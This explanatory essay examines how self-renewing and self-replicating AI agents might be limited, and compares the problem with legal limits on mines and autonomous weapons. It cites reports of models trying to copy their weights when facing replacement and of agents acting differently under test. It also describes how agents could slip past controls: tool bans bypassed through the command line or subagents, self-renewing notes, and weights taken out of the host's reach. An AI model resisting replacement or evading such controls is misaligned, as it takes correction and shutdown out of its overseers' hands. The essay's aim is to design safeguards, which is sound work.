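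Neither study measured how long people take to respond. At 30 seconds each, the 1,904 approvals in Waghmare and Sufi's replay would take almost 16 hours in total, or an average of 47 seconds per run, which is a modest delay if someone is at the screen. Saving copies would have made only one of these approvals unnecessary, because only one was for a change to a private file that the software could copy and restore. A coding agent routinely edits such files, so saved copies would probably spare its user many more interruptions.

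## Banning processes that renew or copy themselves

Suppose an agent writes a script that checks a website for five minutes and, just before exiting, schedules itself to run again. Each run stays well within a ten-minute duration cap, but the computer will run the script about 105,000 times a year until someone intervenes. A reversibility requirement would probably allow the script too, as it would the nightly file transfers described earlier.

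A ban on self-renewing processes targets this case. Its scope is hard to define because an agent can arrange to keep running in several ways, and a lot of useful software does the same.

### What a ban has to cover

Scheduled jobs are the simplest case. A nightly backup that an administrator sets up will run indefinitely, but it doesn't arrange its own continuation, so the ban doesn't need to cover it. If an agent is asked to set up the backup instead, a reasonable rule would let it do so once the administrator has approved the schedule and an end date. The rule should also forbid the job from creating further jobs. Otherwise, approving one five-minute job would amount to approving every later job it led to.

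A ban also has to apply to subagents. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured which of 599 possible outcomes three coding agents can cause, such as deleting a file outside the project. In Codex and OpenCode, a subagent had as much authority as the agent that started it. In Gemini CLI, a general-purpose subagent also had as much authority as its parent, but an investigator subagent had much less.

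OpenCode has a planning mode that keeps the main agent from using its normal file-editing tool. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could still produce the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode, because it could use the command line or delegate to another agent. Taking away an agent's scheduling tool would likewise not stop it from scheduling tasks if it could still reach the scheduler from the command line.

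Saved instructions are harder to regulate. Many agents keep notes for later sessions, and a note recording where the tests are is harmless. But a note with instructions to check a website and save the same note again can keep a task going across sessions, as a self-renewing script would, even though no process runs between sessions and a person starts each one. Such text can also spread. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a demonstration of a prompt that copied itself from one AI application to another. Software can't reliably separate information from instructions, so a ban might instead require every note to expire and prevent notes from granting permissions or extending budgets.

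The main question about copies on other machines is what counts as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. The script doesn't meet this definition because it copies no model. Neither does an agent that installs only its control program on a second machine and keeps calling a model that a company hosts. A ban should treat copying the weights as the more serious violation, because the company that hosts the model can stop the other kind of copy by closing the account but can't stop an agent that way once it has taken the weights elsewhere.

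### Spawning and self-continuation as ordinary features

Ke (2026), in *Quine*, describes a system that runs each AI agent as an ordinary process of the operating system. The agent manages its own life with three operations that Unix programs have used for decades:

- *fork* starts a child agent with its own task;
- *exec* replaces the agent with a fresh instance that has the same task but an empty context, the text that the model is working with;
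- *exit* ends the agent.

In one run, an agent had to search 1,000 files in eight turns, which was too few to inspect them one by one. It started ten child agents, and some of these started another 25 between them, bringing the total to 36 sessions. If every session had the same eight-turn limit, the job could have used up to 288 turns.

Other agents had to find a passage in texts of up to 279,000 tokens. When an agent's context filled up, it saved its progress and used *exec* to continue with an empty context. One agent did this nine times in a single run. The method succeeded on all eight samples, while loading the whole text at once failed on five. Ke presents these runs as demonstrations that the design works, not as performance tests.

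A complete ban on spawning and self-continuation would have prevented both kinds of run, although neither is suspicious. A better rule would let an agent split or renew its work within an approved job but forbid it to continue past the job's limits.

### Why no checker can read the answer from the program

No general test can determine in advance whether a program will run forever, so we can't rely on one to reject such programs before they run. The mathematician Alan Turing published the argument for this in 1936. In modern terms, it goes as follows.

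1. Suppose that a program H could take the text of any program, along with its input, and always report correctly whether that program would eventually stop.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H reports that P would stop, D loops forever. If H reports that P would not stop, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D will stop, D loops forever. If H reports that D will loop forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

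Checking only for self-scheduling runs into the same problem. If we add a last line to a program, and that line schedules a successor, the new program schedules a successor only if the original program stops. A perfect test for scheduling would therefore also be a perfect test for stopping, which is impossible.

Turing's result rules out a test that works for every program. Many individual programs are easy to judge, and a reviewer who reads the five-minute script will see the line that restarts it. But suppose the script restarts itself unless it has found positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2. In 1990, nobody could have proved whether it would ever end. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, published in 1995, implies that it would not. Scripts that wait for outside events are also hard to judge. If the script restarts itself until a website is working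 again, a reviewer can't tell from its text whether it will end.

A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could look for a repeated state. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states. A practical checker can instead accept only programs it can prove will stop, though it will also reject some harmless ones.

### Bounded loops, budgets and leases

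Some programming languages make the proof easy by allowing only bounded loops, whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Every program in such a language ends, but it may run for a very long time. Ten nested loops of 1,000 repetitions each take 10³⁰ steps, which would require more than 30 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

Limiting loops doesn't stop the script, because it contains no loop and the scheduler does the repeating. Linux has a gap of this kind. It lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system only if it can verify that they will finish. But since 2021 these programs have been able to set timers, and the code that a timer triggers can set the timer again.

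Metered execution counts a program's steps and halts the program when its budget runs out, so the system doesn't need to predict what the program will do. Users of the Ethereum blockchain, for example, pay for the steps their programs take, and the network halts a program that exceeds its payment. A meter stops any endless loop within a run, but the chain of runs continues if each run of the script receives a new budget.

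The budget therefore has to cover the whole chain, and usage across the chain can be difficult to track. On Linux, a limit on processor time applies to each process separately, so a new child starts from zero. Linux can also track a group of processes, and children stay in their parent's group unless something moves them. But the scheduler starts the script's successor, so the successor may end up in a different group. The scheduler would have to record which job requested each run and count the run against that job's budget.

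Even a shared budget may take a long time to run out. The script spends most of its five minutes waiting and might use one second of processor time per run. A ten-hour budget would then cover 36,000 runs, or 125 days. If each run scheduled its successor for the following day, the same budget would last almost a century.

A lease limits calendar time directly by letting a process run only until a set date unless someone renews it. Home routers lease network addresses to phones and laptops in this way, and the devices request renewals automatically. Expiry frees the addresses of devices that have left the network, but with automatic renewal it wouldn't stop a script that schedules its own next run, because the script could renew its lease just as easily. The seven-day expiry of recurring tasks in Claude Code has a similar weakness if Claude can create the task again.

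The script stops when its lease ends if only an outside party can renew the lease and every successor inherits the original end date. Yudkowsky's replicating nanomachines needed the same kind of inheritance for their self-destruct mechanism. The lease also has to control something the script can't run without, such as its user account on the machine. If the lease covered only the website's password, the script would keep running and fail to log in every five minutes. Weapons law applies a related idea to mines that must deactivate themselves.

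| Method | Does it stop the script? |
|---|---|
| Ten-minute duration cap | No, because each run takes five minutes |
| Bounded loops only | No, if the program can reach the scheduler |
| Separate budget for each run | No, because each successor gets a new one |
| One budget for the whole chain | Yes, but possibly only after years |
| Lease that the script can renew | No |
| Lease that only an outside party can renew | Yes, when the lease ends |
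| Blocking requests to the scheduler | Yes, if the script has no other way to restart |

Blocking is the quickest of these methods. A gate like the one Khan built for approvals could hold every scheduling request until a person decides. An outside lease is slower, but it also stops chains that got past the gate, as long as they stay on machines the lease controls. Neither method can stop a copy on someone else's machine.

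### Red lines on replication

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed that AI systems should be unable to replicate or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance" (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent couldn't avoid it by building a slightly different successor. The signatories included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, 2024).

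The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton; and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Its examples include a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". But the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, so signing doesn't commit anyone to this ban.

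*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is stricter. It states that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate", with no exception for human approval. More than 900 people have signed it, including Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

No government appears to have turned any of these statements into a binding ban by early December 2026. The nearest measures treat replication as a risk to study, or deal with related dangers:

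- The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the risks that need attention, but the law doesn't prohibit them.
- A U.S. bill would make a federal oversight plan analyze "self-replication capabilities", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. It doesn't name replication, but its definition of lost control includes a model that gains unauthorized access to its own weights.
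- In September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a bill against superintelligent AI and systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

On November 9, 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text containing a related promise: developers will provide ways to interrupt their models. The text also supports evaluations, which should cover loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* counts companies' own safety frameworks as a start, but the threshold it quotes, from OpenAI, concerns cyberattacks.

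An international agreement by the campaign's deadline looks unlikely. At the UN Security Council in September, the United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Scientists have also shifted some of their attention. The latest IDAIS declaration focuses on cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

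### Tests of replication ability

The Beijing rule limits what systems are able to do, so applying it requires measuring that ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of tests for this called RepliBench, which covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it also cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without prompting.

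The test results behind that judgment date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested the whole process rather than separate skills, from breaking into a machine to running a working copy there, and found that models could do it. The paper measures ability, not inclination, but it cites earlier work in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to other servers after learning that they would be replaced.

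Many of the skills in these tests are useful for ordinary work. An agent that can rent a server, install software and keep it running can do much of a system administrator's job, and it also has much of what it needs to replicate. A ban on the ability to replicate would therefore need a threshold, and any cautious threshold would probably exclude capable coding agents. A ban on unapproved copying would allow those agents, but it would depend on controls that work even when an agent tries to get around them.

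It would also depend on what counts as approval. In a test scenario from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of a service to save resources. An owner who tells an agent to keep such a service available hasn't asked for copies of the agent, but making them may be an obvious way to follow the instruction. To satisfy the Beijing wording, approval should probably specify the copies, the machines they may run on and the date they must stop.

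### What a ban would cost

Security monitors and backups have to keep running. A monitor is useless once its lease lapses, and a company may not discover that its backups have stopped until it needs one. Programs that monitor AI agents must run at least as long as the agents, so a careless ban could weaken oversight.

Most of these programs can keep running without renewing themselves. An administrator can put them on a list, and a supervising program can start them on schedule and restart them after a crash. If agents can't change the list, a nightly backup keeps running because a person approved it and can withdraw that approval. The ban then requires one approval for each program an agent asks to add.

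Leases take more staff time because the approvals recur. If a company has 200 persistent jobs and someone spends two minutes on each renewal, weekly leases take almost seven hours a week and monthly leases take about an hour and a half a week. The company could reserve short leases for jobs that agents created and give longer ones to fixed programs that people have reviewed. If the job is a monitor, the system should raise an alarm well before its lease ends.

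A backup of a server that runs an agent contains the agent's program, its notes and perhaps its weights, so the agent may start again if someone restores the server after a shutdown. But a ban on all copies would destroy evidence as well as backups. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights. It makes more sense to allow stored copies and require approval before anyone runs one.

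Always-on assistants would lose the most, since their owners want them to continue without being asked. Under a weekly lease, an assistant could still start subagents and clear its context as often as needed, and the owner would only have to confirm once a week that it should continue. But if the owner went away for two weeks and forgot, the assistant would stop partway through the trip, perhaps when it was most useful. A one-year lease would avoid this but could leave a faulty assistant running for months.

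## Legal limits on how long and how far weapons may act

The closest thing in law to a lease that lapses by default is a rule about landmines. An aircraft can scatter hundreds of mines in seconds, and each can stay armed for decades. In 1996, governments agreed on how soon some mines must stop working and how many may fail to do so. The newer rules for weapons that choose their own targets are much less exact.

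### Thirty days, then 120

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its *Amended Protocol II* covers mines, including "remotely delivered" ones, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter over an area. The protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, the kind meant to injure people:

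- At most 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it. Between them, the two mechanisms may leave at most one activated mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

If an aircraft drops 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 can remain after a month, but no more than ten may still work after four months.

According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, anti-personnel mines laid by hand must either have self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms or stay inside a fenced, marked and monitored area. A limit on area can therefore replace the limit on time.

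The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines is weaker. These mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the backup has to work once the mine no longer serves its military purpose, which an inspector can't determine from the date alone. When states discussed stricter rules for these mines in 2006, a paper published by UNODA listed their "active life" among the most controversial issues.

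A mine's classification can therefore decide whether the 30-day limit applies. When Austria joined the protocol, it declared that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off if someone tampers with it. The Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank records this declaration and one by Belarus under a clause that let states delay compliance for their older mines by up to nine years.

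### Why each mine needs two mechanisms

A mine can destroy itself only if its timer and detonator both work. If either fails, the mine can stay armed. Deactivation doesn't depend on a mechanism working, because the mine stops functioning when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out. But a deactivated mine leaves its explosive in the ground, so the treaty doesn't rely on deactivation alone.

If the two mechanisms fail independently, their failure rates multiply. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in 1% of mines and the mines will still meet the 0.1% limit, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But suppose cold weather stops some timers and also makes batteries last longer. In the worst case, every mine with a failed backup also has a failed timer, so 1% of all the mines still work after 120 days, ten times the limit.

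Independence also greatly reduces the number of mines a manufacturer must test. Testing 29 mines without a failure gives 95% confidence that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct. Showing directly that no more than one in 1,000 still works would take 2,995 mines without a failure. The manufacturer could instead test the backup separately against a 1% limit, which takes 299 mines without a failure, but the two limits can be multiplied only if the failures are unrelated.

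The treaty's percentages are standards for how mines are designed and built, and the treaty has no inspectors to check that mines meet them. Little public evidence exists on how often the mechanisms fail in war, when mines may land on rock or in deep mud. After the 1991 Gulf War, clearance crews in Kuwait found American scatterable mines that had not destroyed themselves. Calculating a failure rate from such finds requires knowing how many mines fell in the area, and comparing that rate with the one-in-1,000 limit also requires knowing how many of the remaining mines could still explode.

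### Are self-destructing mines acceptable?

According to a later U.S. Senate report, the Senate wanted self-destruct devices on all remotely delivered mines when it approved the original convention. On this view, mines are a problem mainly because they outlast the war. A field with ten working mines is far less dangerous than one with 10,000.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which the United States has not joined, bans all anti-personnel mines, with or without timers. Its preamble, reprinted in *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* (National Academies Press), describes mines as killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians.

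Supporters of the ban make the strong objection that even a better timer only shortens the danger and doesn't affect whom a mine injures. During its 30 days, a mine will injure a farmer as readily as a soldier. Leftover mines also keep people off the land even if almost all of them are dead, because a clearance crew can't tell from the surface which batteries are flat.

### Time and area in US policy

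The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

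Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the original directive limited only time; the limit on area was added in 2023. The addition matters for anything that moves, since a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour can be 67 kilometers away after 40 minutes. Scharre also points out that the Pentagon softened the requirement, which used to be that testing would "ensure" this behavior.

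The directive sets no figure for either limit. A commander might give a drone 40 minutes to find radar stations inside a square five kilometers wide, or a week to search a whole province. This rule alone would not prevent the larger search, although the law of war might.

Even a clearly defined area can leave doubt about what the commander intended. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, even within the approved area.

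Asking the operator requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The weapon then has to end the engagement, so the rule gives the enemy an easy way to defeat it. Armies therefore have a strong reason to want weapons that can keep fighting without a link. According to Just Security, Russia has used a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly select and attack targets without one. Ending an engagement also requires a safe way to stop, because a drone carrying explosives can't just switch off above a town.

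The Pentagon mostly enforces the directive itself. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. The public can't easily check the results. DefenseScoop reports in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

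The rules may also change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that would write the review process into law and require that people have ways to intervene or stop an attack. The House version left more to the Pentagon.

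### The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva draft

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits of this kind in a binding treaty. Since 2021, it has recommended that states restrict the types of targets an autonomous weapon may attack, and how long, over what area and on what scale it may operate. It also wants states to keep these weapons away from civilians and ensure that people can supervise them and switch them off in time.

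These limits matter because the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A road that is empty at noon may have a school bus on it at three. A weapon that shuts down at 12:20 leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date.

The ICRC wants states to prohibit weapons whose effects people can't predict, because it doesn't think limits are enough for every weapon. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommends banning weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. That would allow attacks on a tank but not on an ordinary bridge that an army is using.

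States have been discussing similar ideas in Geneva, in a group of governmental experts under the CCW. The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from December 2025, includes measures that states "should" take:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
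- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.

The "and/or" wording could allow an off switch alone, which might not work if the enemy is jamming the radio. The 1996 protocol requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have two mechanisms, both of which work without an outside signal.

| | Time | Area | Permitted failures | Status |
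|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, remotely delivered anti-personnel mines | 30 days, with a backup by 120 | No fixed size | 10%, then one in 1,000 | Binding on its members |
| Directive 3000.09 | Set by the commander and operator | Set by the commander and operator | No figure | US military policy |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | A limit, but no figure | A defined perimeter | No figure | Not binding |

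Negotiators would find it hard to agree on a single time limit, because a ship's defensive gun may need to be ready for months but fire for only seconds, while a drone may search for an hour before it attacks. They could set different limits for different types of weapons, as the mine protocol does, but they would first have to agree on the types.

### The Geneva talks after November 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which takes place every five years. Before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

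The conference ended early on November 21 with a weaker result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be binding. The experts will also make recommendations on that question.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Any one of the three could block the rules because the CCW needs the consent of all 128 members. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but the CCW cannot adopt rules by majority vote.

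Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarizes other outlets' coverage, cites reports that, among the opponents, Russia deliberately delayed the talks while American delegates looked for a compromise. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The newsletter also notes that news reports conflict on France and Germany. One lists them among the countries that preferred non-binding rules, and another among those calling for a strict timetable for binding ones.

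According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the experts' text creates no new legal standards and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

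### Clocks, fences and batches

An inspector can check the mine rule without knowing what any commander intended. The inspector takes a sample from a production batch, starts the timers, waits 30 days and counts the mines that remain. The result is evidence about the rest of the batch because the mines are similar and mostly fail independently of one another.

Copies of a program are identical, so they tend to fail together. A date-handling bug that keeps one copy from shutting down will do the same to every other copy in the same situation, so running 2,995 copies on the same task may reveal little more than running one. Testers have to vary the situations, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 means nothing until someone specifies which situations count and how common each one is. An AI agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test.

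A mine also can't reset its timer, lay another mine or move somewhere else, whereas an agent with enough access can do the equivalent of all three.

Area limits carry over only partly to AI agents. A company can list the servers that an agent may contact and block everything else, and an inspector can read the list and test the block. But a single email through a permitted server can affect people anywhere. The Pentagon's time and area rule does not cover this case, because Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous cyber capabilities as well as mines.

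The pair of mechanisms is easier to copy. An agent could have both a shutdown command and a lease that only an outside service can renew. The lease would run out, like a mine's battery, even if the command never arrived. But the two should not depend on the same component. A faulty program that handled both could fail to send the command and keep renewing the lease.

Renewal is also much easier for software. An army that wants to keep a scattered minefield working has to replace the mines every month, which takes an order, an aircraft and new mines. Renewing an agent's lease takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing.
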